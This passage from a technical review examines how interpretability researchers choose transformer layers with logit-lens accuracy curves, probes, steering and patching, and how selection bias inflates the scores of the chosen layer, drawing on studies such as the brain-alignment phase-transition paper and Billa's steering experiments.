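A model using early exit can produce acceptable tokens and still get the solution wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 12 of 60 arithmetic problems with early exit. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 60 correct solutions to 10, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60 to 28. A stricter confidence threshold raised the three scores only to 34, 11 and 40, respectively.

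Errors also accumulate, because the model predicts each new token from text that includes the tokens already taken from early layers. When Kaplan took every token from halfway through a 24-layer model, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

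## Using accuracy curves to choose layers to study

Researchers also use accuracy curves to decide which layers to examine. With a 32-layer model, they could make 32 versions of every plot, but most papers show only one or two. The choice matters because a pattern at layer 25 may be missing at layer 10.

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues chose layers by comparing three curves. To study how language models change during training, they tested 23 to 28 checkpoints (saved copies) each of OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and LLM-jp. All three models have 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters.

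The first curve shows how well each layer predicts human brain activity. Six people watched 8.3 hours of films and television dramas in a scanner. Nakagi and colleagues gave the models written descriptions of the scenes and fitted a linear formula that predicts activity at each point in the brain from a layer's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity in recordings not used for fitting.

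The second curve comes from a probe that predicts each neuron's activation from the correct option, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. The probe's score is again a correlation. The third curve is benchmark accuracy under the logit lens, with full-vocabulary scoring.

These measures changed abruptly during training. After roughly 1 to 10 billion tokens, brain prediction and benchmark accuracy rose sharply. Between about 10 and 300 billion tokens, accuracy stagnated and brain prediction fell. After that, accuracy and probing scores rose sharply, and brain prediction recovered slightly. Nakagi and colleagues call these changes three phase transitions. The table shows the layers where each measure had its transition, the layers where all three did, and the layer they chose:

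| Model | Brain prediction | Probing | Lens accuracy | All three | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 20–28 | 19–32 | 22–32 | 22–28 | 25 |
| OLMo-0724 | 30–32 | 25–32 | 28–32 | 30–32 | 30 |
| LLM-jp | 15–28 | 19–32 | 20–32 | 20–28 | 25 |

Within the overlap, they took the layer where the transitions looked most prominent, without giving a formula for prominence.

The accuracy curve had little influence on the result. Without it, the overlaps would be 20–28, 30–32 and 19–28, and all three chosen layers would still qualify. The curve alone would have allowed every layer from 20, 22 or 28, depending on the model, to the end of the network. Brain prediction rules out the last four layers in OLMo-2 and LLM-jp. This fits the studies reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), where the match with brain activity tends to peak in intermediate or mid-to-late layers. In OLMo-0724,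 however, the brain transition appears only in the last three layers.

### Choosing layers for the pattern they show

Nakagi and colleagues chose layers because those layers showed three transitions, then reported three transitions at those layers as their main finding. This is partly circular, because the brain and probing curves in their main results come from the chosen layers. The benchmark curve doesn't have this problem because it comes from the models' actual output.

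The finding applies to only some of each model's layers, which is probably a bigger problem than sampling error in the accuracy curve. All three transitions appeared in 7 of OLMo-2's layers, 3 of OLMo-0724's and 9 of LLM-jp's. The paper says that the pattern belongs to later layers, but its abstract attributes the transitions to the models as a whole. Sampling error is small because the MMLU data contained 13,571 questions, enough to bring the standard error of an accuracy below half a percentage point.

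Several further checks partly address this objection. Neighbouring layers gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on one exact layer. But layers 24 and 26 of OLMo-2 and LLM-jp, and layer 31 of OLMo-0724, were in the overlap, so they had met the same selection criteria. Only layer 29 of OLMo-0724 was outside the overlap. If that layer behaves like layer 30, the boundaries in the table are approximate.

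The same layers gave similar benchmark and probing results on CommonsenseQA, ARC and HellaSwag. If Nakagi and colleagues chose the layers using MMLU, the benchmark in their main figures, these results are a fair test of the probing curve on new data. The brain curve uses scene descriptions and is the same for every benchmark, so these results do not test it. The results for all six participants are more useful for testing the brain curve, although the paper does not say whose recordings were used to choose the layers.

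The fourth model, Amber, offers weaker support. Nakagi and colleagues found a brain transition around layer 22 and reported that layer, so they chose a new layer after seeing the data. Amber also has 32 layers, and keeping layer 25 would have been a stricter test. Amber's benchmark performance never got past the first rise, and its late rise in probing scores was smaller than in the other models.

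Layer 25 of OLMo-2 showed no transitions on text in Chinese, a language the model had not learned, so the layer doesn't produce transitions for every input. But this doesn't rule out selection bias, because transitions that came from a lucky choice of layer on English data would also disappear on Chinese data.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) provide some outside evidence for the fall in brain prediction. They found that language models become worse at predicting human reading behaviour after a certain point in training, and linked this change to the rapid emergence of specialised attention heads. The support is indirect because reading behaviour is a different measure from brain activity.

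### The lens and the analysis use different vectors

Nakagi and colleagues applied the lens to hidden states in the residual stream, but their brain and probing analyses used the activations of MLP neurons. MLP activations reflect only what a single block computes, so lens accuracy can be high at layer 25 even if the MLP block there contributes nothing to the answer.

This difference may matter for OLMo-0724, because Wiegreffe and colleagues found that in its instruction-tuned version, attention rather than the MLP blocks separates the right letter from the others. A jump in lens accuracy at some layer could therefore come entirely from attention.

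The mismatch probably had little effect on which layers were chosen, because the two measures taken from MLP activations select almost the same layers without the lens. It would be a serious problem for a study that used only a lens curve to choose which MLP neurons to examine. Such a study could apply the lens to each block's own output, or probe the MLP activations directly.

### Learning to reply with a letter

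The first rise in benchmark accuracy may show that a model has learned to reply with a letter before it can pick the right one. Nakagi and colleagues counted an output as correct only if it exactly matched the answer. With this scoring, a model that learns only to reply with a letter can go from close to 0% to about 25% by guessing. Its full-vocabulary accuracy under the logit lens would rise in the same way.

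Nakagi and colleagues interpret this rise as the start of instruction following. Their prompts include an instruction to answer with a single letter, but also five solved examples that end in a letter. A model could copy the format from the examples without following the instruction. Removing the instruction, or replacing it with an instruction to do something else, would distinguish between the two explanations.

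Nakagi and colleagues take the late rise in accuracy during the third transition as a sign that the models are becoming able to solve the tasks, but the rise may also partly reflect the models learning to answer by letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw OLMo-0724's ability to name the right letter rise abruptly between 335 and 420 billion tokens (at about 4.2 million tokens per step), shortly after the third transition begins. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the related OLMo-7B-0424 began to answer by letter at about the same stage, and its earlier cloze scores suggest that it already had some of the knowledge.

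Learning to match options to letters could also raise the probing curve. The probe predicts activations at the final position from the correct option, and those activations should depend more on the correct option once the model moves that option's letter there. Matching options to letters can't explain the late recovery in brain prediction, because the scene descriptions contain no options or letters.

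A small model may never learn to answer by letter. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on MMLU by letter after 4 trillion training tokens, which is close to chance. It scored 67.5% on HellaSwag, where the evaluation used the better of letter and cloze scoring.

The transitions are also hard to date. Nakagi and colleagues stress that the precise timing is the same across models, but none of their three main models has a checkpoint between about 300 and 630 billion tokens. If the models went through their third transitions at different points in that gap, the transitions would still appear to happen at the same time.

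Researchers can distinguish a model learning the answer format from a model gaining knowledge by scoring every training checkpoint on exact match, option-restricted accuracy and cloze accuracy, and comparing when each rises.

### Other rules for choosing layers

Many studies choose the layer with the highest probe score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes at 32 layers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It used the layer with the highest score, taking the earliest if several tied. The scores came from cross-validation within the training data, so the final evaluation data did not influence the choice of layer.

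The layer that scores highest on one dataset may work badly on others. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a rule based on validation data picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B for two probes. At layer 4, the first probe scored between 0.47 and 0.65 on five evaluations, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then used role-play data to choose layer 22 instead. The probe's scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 at that layer, higher than at layer 4 on two evaluations but lower on three. A score of 0.17 means that the probe usually ranked the examples in the wrong order, so changing the layer did not make it reliable on every evaluation.

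Such early layers may be picked because they contain the most information about surface wording. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias in two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On its mixed data, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and bias type. On its easier data, the probes were almost perfect at every depth, so the highest score was not useful for choosing a layer to study.

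Researchers can use a threshold instead of picking a single best layer. *StateSwap* (2026) compares a model's hidden states when it approaches a multiple-choice question by supporting options with those when it eliminates options. It keeps every layer where the separation between the two groups of hidden states is above about 80% of the maximum. In each model, these layers form one unbroken interval. The researchers chose 80% after inspecting the results, because it matched the layers where the two groups looked most distinct in a separate plot.

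A threshold set relative to the highest score always selects at least one layer, even if the signal is weak everywhere. An absolute threshold is better when no layer contains the information, because it can select none. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses an absolute threshold, an F1 score above 0.7, to choose layers for steering, but it scores each layer on the same data used to compute that layer's steering vector, so the scores are probably too high.

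Other researchers choose a layer at a fixed relative depth. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) took activations from 75% of the way through its Qwen and Mistral models. The middle of the network is another common choice, and *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it. On 32 tasks that use hidden states to compare or classify texts, the best layer was often near the middle and beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. These tasks have little to do with producing an answer letter, so the result may not apply to multiple-choice questions.

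Using a fixed depth is simple and leaves little room for choosing a convenient result, but it can miss the relevant layers. For the three models in the brain study, 75% of depth is layer 24. This layer falls within the overlap for OLMo-2 and LLM-jp, but in OLMo-0724 the overlap begins six layers later. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier work had used layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of depth, but a search over layers found the best results at 62%. Researchers can also compare depths loosely. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes its steering layers as at similar relative depths, although they range from 41% to 62%.

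When the change happens over several layers, a window of layers is a better choice than a single layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a 28-layer model not to use a particular word and tracked that word's probability with the logit lens. The probability stayed near zero through layer 21 (counting from 0), then differed between successful and failed attempts in layers 22 to 27. The study then searched these layers for the components responsible. But a word's probability stays near zero until its logit approaches those of the top tokens, so the attempts may have begun to differ earlier. Plotting the logits would help check this.

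*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* also used lens results to infer what a band of layers does. In both of its models, agreement with the final output rose from layer 21 towards 100%, which the researchers took as a sign that these layers prepare the next token. Agreement always reaches 100% at the last layer, so only where the rise occurs is informative.

### How choosing the best layer inflates its score

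The highest score among several layers usually overstates that layer's true accuracy, because it partly reflects luck. Suppose ten layers all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests them on 200 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 65%.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all layers answer the same questions and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. If $a$ is the true accuracy, $N$ the number of questions and $\rho$ the correlation between any two layers' results on the same question, the best of $k$ layers averages about

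$$a + m_k\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}.$$

Here $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten layers and 2.07 for 32. For a true accuracy of 60% and 200 questions, this gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Questions that only one of two layers gets right | Best of 10 layers | Best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 65.3% | 67.2% |
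| 0.5 | 48 | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| 0.8 | 19 | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 61.2% | 61.6% |

(The formula assumes the same correlation for every pair of layers, whereas real layers are more alike when they are close together.)

The bias is small when layers give nearly the same answers, but the choice of layer is then nearly arbitrary too. Four times as many questions would halve the bias. Searching over combinations of layers would increase it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) searched for the combination with the highest probe accuracy and chose nine layers of Gemma-2-2B. There are about 3 million ways to choose nine of that model's 26 layers, although the search may not have tried them all.

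Selection bias can also make an intermediate layer seem better than the output. If the output's true accuracy is also 60%, its test score will average 60%, while the best score among the ten layers will average up to 65%. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models of the brain's electrical activity. In 36 cases, it compared choosing a layer on the test data with choosing one on separate validation data. Choosing on validation data lowered the selected layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output when chosen on the test data, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output.

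Eleven intermediate-layer advantages remained. The largest was a gap of 0.202, but a copy of the model with random weights had a similar curve, so training could not explain that advantage.

The bias from choosing the best layer and reporting its accuracy on the same data can be much smaller in language-model studies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and divided the words it asked about into three groups. It chose the best layer using two groups and tested that layer on the third, holding out each group in turn. The highest accuracy any layer reached on all the words was only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points above the accuracy on the held-out groups.

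### Ways to reduce selection bias

The most direct remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another. With 400 questions, for example, a researcher could use 200 for each step. If all ten layers are equally accurate, the chosen layer will average 60% on the second set, even if it scored higher on the first by chance. Rotating the groups, as in the study of character information, uses all the data.

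The data used to choose a layer must be large enough and include the cases of interest. *PRISM* (2026) chose its probe layers on validation data and left the test data untouched. But for its Qwen model, the validation data contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. A layer that does well on those two examples may have learned to recognise the scenario rather than unsafe responses. The paper also warns that its validation scores don't account for picking the best of many layers.

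The contents of the selection set can also change the conclusion. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook language and tested them on other styles of writing. Performance outside textbook language fell by 0.095 on average when the researchers chose the best layer separately for each style, and by 0.160 when they chose a layer from textbook data alone. The larger figure is a better estimate of how much performance will drop on unfamiliar styles, because the layer was chosen without data from the styles used for testing.

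Researchers can avoid selecting a layer based on the results by fixing it in advance, either at a relative depth or by taking it from an earlier study of the same model. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) chose the layer nearest 75% of depth in advance and repeated its main experiment at 50%, 62.5% and 87.5%. The repeats matter because a fixed depth can easily miss the best layers, so a null result at one depth might only mean that the researchers tested the wrong layer.

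Results for neighbouring layers show whether the exact choice of layer matters. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 in a correlation-based score, so choosing any of them would have led to the same conclusions. Scores were lower on a separate test split than on the validation data in nine of 12 models. Chance alone would produce at least nine drops about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a remaining bias.

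Similar scores at neighbouring layers can't replace a separate selection set, because a sample of questions that happens to suit layer 25 will probably suit layers 24 and 26 too. The brain study could combine these remedies by choosing layers using three of its six participants and one benchmark. It could then use the other participants and benchmarks to report results for the chosen layers, their neighbours and a few distant layers.

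## Whether the chosen layer is the right one to change

Choosing a layer on separate data makes its accuracy figure more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the state at that layer. Researchers test this by adding a vector to the state (steering) or patching in a state from another run, then checking whether the answer changes. If these changes worked best at the layers with the highest accuracy, researchers could use an accuracy curve to find the right layer to change with little computation.

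### Steering at the most accurate layer

Billa tested this on the five kinds of prompt described earlier. For each kind, Billa picked one frequent answer as the target, such as "Spanish" for geography, and separated the prompts with that answer from the rest. The steering vector at layer $l$ is the difference between the average states of the two groups:

$$d_l = \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{target}} - \bar{h}_l^{\,\text{other}}.$$

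Billa added this vector to the other prompts at layer $l$ and measured how much the target's probability rose. Doing this at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B gives a curve of steering effects to compare with the logit lens accuracy curve. The last two columns of the table show the steering effect at each lens's most accurate layer, as a share of the effect at the layer where steering works best.

| Prompts | Number with the target answer | Correlation of accuracy and effect | After controlling for depth | Share of best effect, logit lens | Share of best effect, tuned lens |
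|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | 4 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Sequences | 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 100% | 47% |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 100% | −2% |
| Analogies | 3 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 100% | 8% |
| Geography | 56 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.1% | 100% |

For all five kinds together, the correlation was 0.78, or 0.51 after controlling for depth. The control is necessary because accuracy and steering effect both rise late in the network, which alone would make them correlate, but it removes only a linear trend. Lens accuracy stays at zero for more than half of the layers and then climbs steeply, so if the steering effect has a similar shape for some other reason, much of the correlation will remain. The two columns also use different kinds of correlation (Spearman, then Pearson), so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

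Another of Billa's measures suggests that depth explains a good deal. Billa nudged each state in random directions and recorded how much the output changed. This sensitivity isn't tied to any particular answer, yet its correlation with the steering effect was −0.99 for arithmetic, −0.92 for analogies and −0.83 for sequences, all stronger than the correlations for lens accuracy.

Always steering at the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, also does nearly as well as using the accuracy curve to choose a layer. It gives at least 99% of the best effect for sequences, word changes and analogies, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography.

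Geography is the only case where the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy is not the layer where steering works best. The last layer has an accuracy of 28%, but steering works best at layer 22 (counting from 0), where accuracy is 26%. In a separate comparison, Billa leaves out the last layer, and layer 22 then has the highest accuracy.

This exclusion matters for the other prompts too. As explained earlier, Billa's lens appears to give wrong results at Gemma's last layer. A correct lens would show the model's own accuracy there, which is higher than the lens's accuracy at any earlier layer for every kind of prompt except arithmetic (78% against 71% on sequences, for example). With a correct lens, researchers following the rule would pick the last layer in four of the five cases unless they excluded it. Steering at the last layer had almost no effect on geography, but this may have the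 same cause. If the code took the last state after normalisation, that layer's steering vector would have been on the wrong scale.

The tuned lens finds the best layer only for geography. For arithmetic it picks the last layer, so excluding that layer might help here too. For sequences and analogies it picks layer 21, which is three layers too early. Billa argues that the logit lens works better because the model decodes a steered state with its own unembedding, without a learned correction. It may also matter that the tuned lens is trained to predict the result of later layers, so it can be accurate at layers too early for a steering vector to be effective.

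Billa's linear probe was no better at identifying which layer to change. It scored above 93% at every layer, even though steering in early layers had no effect. On sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probe did better on arithmetic, where steering at its best layer produced 87% of the largest effect, and on geography, where it produced 40%.

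### Why readable layers might respond to steering

Billa's explanation is that the last step of the model is roughly linear, so that adding a vector to the state adds the vector's own unembedded scores to the output:

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l + d_l) \approx W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l) + W_U\,\text{norm}(d_l).$$

If unembedding the vector gives "Spanish" a high score, adding the vector should make "Spanish" more likely. Lens accuracy would then predict how well steering works, because it is high at layers where the states for different answers already differ along directions that the unembedding uses. In three models, the target's score in the unembedded vector correlated with the steering effect across concepts, at 0.73 to 0.84. The explanation also fits the result for odd and even numbers, where steering had almost no effect even though the lens reached 27% accuracy. The target "odd" ranked below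 13,000th in the unembedded vector.

Like the logit lens, this approximation ignores the remaining layers, so it should work best near the output. Steering there may only write a word into the state, which could also explain Rana's late centroid moves. In one demonstration, Billa steered a small OLMo model from "London" towards "Paris", and the model completed "The British government is based in" with "Paris, and the French government is based in Paris". This looks more like a push towards a word than a change in what the model represents about Britain.

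Billa also uses the gap in accuracy between the lens and a trained nonlinear network to predict which kind of steering will work. If even the network can't decode the answer, no method should work. If only the network can decode it, simple steering should fail, although more complex methods might succeed. If the lens can decode it, simple steering should work. The gap in best accuracy ranged from 14 points for word changes to 72 for geography.

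Billa puts Gemma's middle layers in the second group because, Billa says, the network was more than 70% accurate at layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt. But the network's best accuracy at any layer was 65% for word changes and 63% for analogies, so the claim can't be right for those two. The network may also have learned some of the answers itself.

Lens accuracy may be more useful for predicting which concepts researchers can steer at all. Billa built 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and compared each pair's peak lens accuracy with its largest steering effect. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation is a floor effect, because pairs that the lens never decodes correctly also show almost no steering effect. Among pairs with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models. It fell to about 0.5 in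 Pythia-2.8B and Gemma, but only 9 and 12 pairs remained, too few to rule out chance.

The evidence on choosing layers is weaker than it appears in the table. The vectors for word changes came from four target prompts and those for analogies from three, both below the minimum of ten in Billa's guidelines for getting a clean direction. Effect sizes also differ between Billa's tables without explanation. For sequences at layer 24, the effect is 0.350 in one table and 0.157 in another. Billa repeated the correlations on three larger models for arithmetic, geography and sequences, and they ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. All the answers were single tokens, so the results may not carry over to longer replies.

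### Steering before the answer is readable

A vector that represents a task can work at much earlier layers than Billa's vectors, which each represent a particular answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are the difference between a model's average state on prompts with solved examples and its average state on prompts without them. Adding one to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task, such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on two versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

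For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best layer for adding the vector averaged about layer 14. With the logit lens, the right token did not appear in the top ten on even 10% of prompts, a loose standard, until layer 24. This makes sense if the vector sets the task and later layers work out the answer. A layer chosen from an accuracy curve would be too late for this kind of steering. The result also contradicts Billa's prediction that simple steering fails at layers where the answer can't be read with the lens.

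Nadaf also makes the stronger claim that steering can work when the lens can't read the answer at any layer. This happened in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in three. On capital cities, for example, steering the base version of Llama reached 88% accuracy, while the lens reached 5.6%.

That 5.6% comes from the last layer, where the lens should match the model's own output. Even after steering, the lens never exceeded 7.8% on this task. If 88% of steered replies contain the right capital, a correct lens at the last layer should usually show that capital, unless the replies begin with other words. Nadaf accepted an answer anywhere in a reply of up to five tokens, but checked the lens only for the answer's first token. The gap may come from this difference in scoring, or from code that looked for the wrong version of the token.

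*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also found that steering can work best at earlier layers than detection. It chose layers of Llama-3.1-8B for detection by a probe's AUROC. To choose layers for steering, it added a vector to the model's activations on a dialogue, asked the model whether the dialogue showed the behaviour, and picked the five neighbouring layers where the vector most shifted the answer towards "yes".

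| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The exact detection layer for deception matters little, because AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20. For the other two behaviours, the gap of nine or ten layers may be partly due to which positions the study steered. It steered the tokens of the dialogue but read the answer at the end of a question that followed the dialogue. Only attention can carry a change from the dialogue tokens to the end of the question, so steering has to happen before the layers where later positions collect this information.

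The best layers for changing the model's verdict may also not be the best for changing its behaviour. On two new sets of deception scenarios, a judge model rated how deceptive the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10, and steering changed the ratings by at most 1.4 points.

A failed intervention doesn't always mean that the layer was wrong. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how happy, sad or frightening Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would rate a story. Steering by adding a probe's weight vector at layer 9, where the probes were close to their best, did not change the ratings, because the shift faded within a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that later layers corrected the shift. They found that steering seven neighbouring layers at once made the effect last until the output.

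But a vector built from the difference between average states worked at a single layer, so the problem was probably the direction of the probe's vector and not the choice of layer. A probe's weights give the direction that best predicts the ratings, but a change along that direction may have little effect on later layers.

### Choosing layers by patching

Patching doesn't require finding a good direction, because it uses states the model itself produced. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, used patching to support their choice of the last quarter of the layers. They measure how much a model's state for a fact changes in those layers when the question is reworded, reformatted, translated or given extra context.

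In the patching test, they ran the model on an altered question and replaced the state at the question's final position with the state from the original question. As a control, they used the state from a question about a different item of the same type, such as another person's native language. The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer to the altered question.

| Depth of the patch | Same item | Different item | Gap in points |
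|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 38% | 36% | 2 |
| 50–75% | 64% | 34% | 30 |
| Final quarter | 87% | 7% | 80 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that late states carry item-specific information. The results support this, but late patches may carry only the finished answer. At the last layer, replacing the state at the final position replaces the model's entire prediction for the next token, so the model produces the first word of its answer to whichever question the patch came from. Any model that answers the original questions correctly would therefore show a large gap at that layer between patches from the original question and patches from other questions, however it stores its knowledge.

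The results at 40% to 50% of depth fit this explanation. The model did about equally well with either patch, so the state at the final position probably contained little about the specific item yet. Later layers could still read the item from the rest of the prompt.

Patching between two questions that ask about the same fact but need different words as answers would help separate knowledge from a finished answer. For example, a researcher could move a state from a late layer on an open question about Earth's core into the multiple-choice version. If the model then answers "iron" instead of "B", the state carried the word itself. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar when patches at late layers made a model answer an MMLU question with "positive" or "negative". It would also help to report separate results for the maths questions that Shi and colleagues used, because the model writes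 out a solution before giving its answer, so the state before the first word is less likely to contain the finished answer.

The choice of layers strongly affects their conclusions. When they ranked models by the stability of individual facts, the ranking from layers at 40% to 60% of depth correlated at only 0.14 with the ranking from the last quarter. If late states mostly contain the answer the model is about to give, the last-quarter ranking may depend more on how consistently a model words its answers than on the knowledge behind them.

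### Locating a fact and editing it

Even a good causal test of where a model carries information may not show where to edit that information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this for facts in GPT-J, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored the original MLP states at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

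One study edited facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block to produce a new answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If causal tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer, and close to zero at most others. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

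With ROME, however, there was little variance left for tracing to explain. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability, so most of the variance must come from the last layer. Other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, give better evidence. For these, the choice of layer explained much less of the variance (58.5% on average over all methods and goals), but tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

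Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model builds up in others. If so, tracing would show where a fact normally passes through the network, while a successful edit would only need a layer where the change is strong enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute. They tested only GPT-J and GPT2-XL, on short factual prompts.

Recent comparisons of probing and steering have had mixed results. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied emotion in three multimodal models and found that the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of depth, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. The paper proposes that steering needs a layer where the information is already readable but enough layers remain to amplify the change. It fitted two thresholds to each model separately, so predicting the exact layer for one model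 is weak support. Its prediction for another model was nine layers too early.

How closely probe accuracy matches the benefit of steering can also depend on the model and the property. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two across layers in speech models. For speakers' gender in Whisper, their correlation was almost zero, and probing worked best at layer 9 but steering at layer 23. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and probing worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

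*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) had more success with multiple-choice questions. It ranked layers by d′, which measures the distance between two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. Across three models and several behaviours, steering at the top-ranked layer gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Using the top three layers gave 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110. Because d′ has no upper limit, it can still distinguish between layers where a probe's accuracy is close to 100%.

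Researchers could use an accuracy curve in the same way, to shortlist a few layers before testing them by steering. They would need to measure the final result on questions they hadn't used to choose the layer, and compare it with the result from a fixed choice such as the second-to-last layer. For task vectors, the shortlist should also include layers well before the curve rises.
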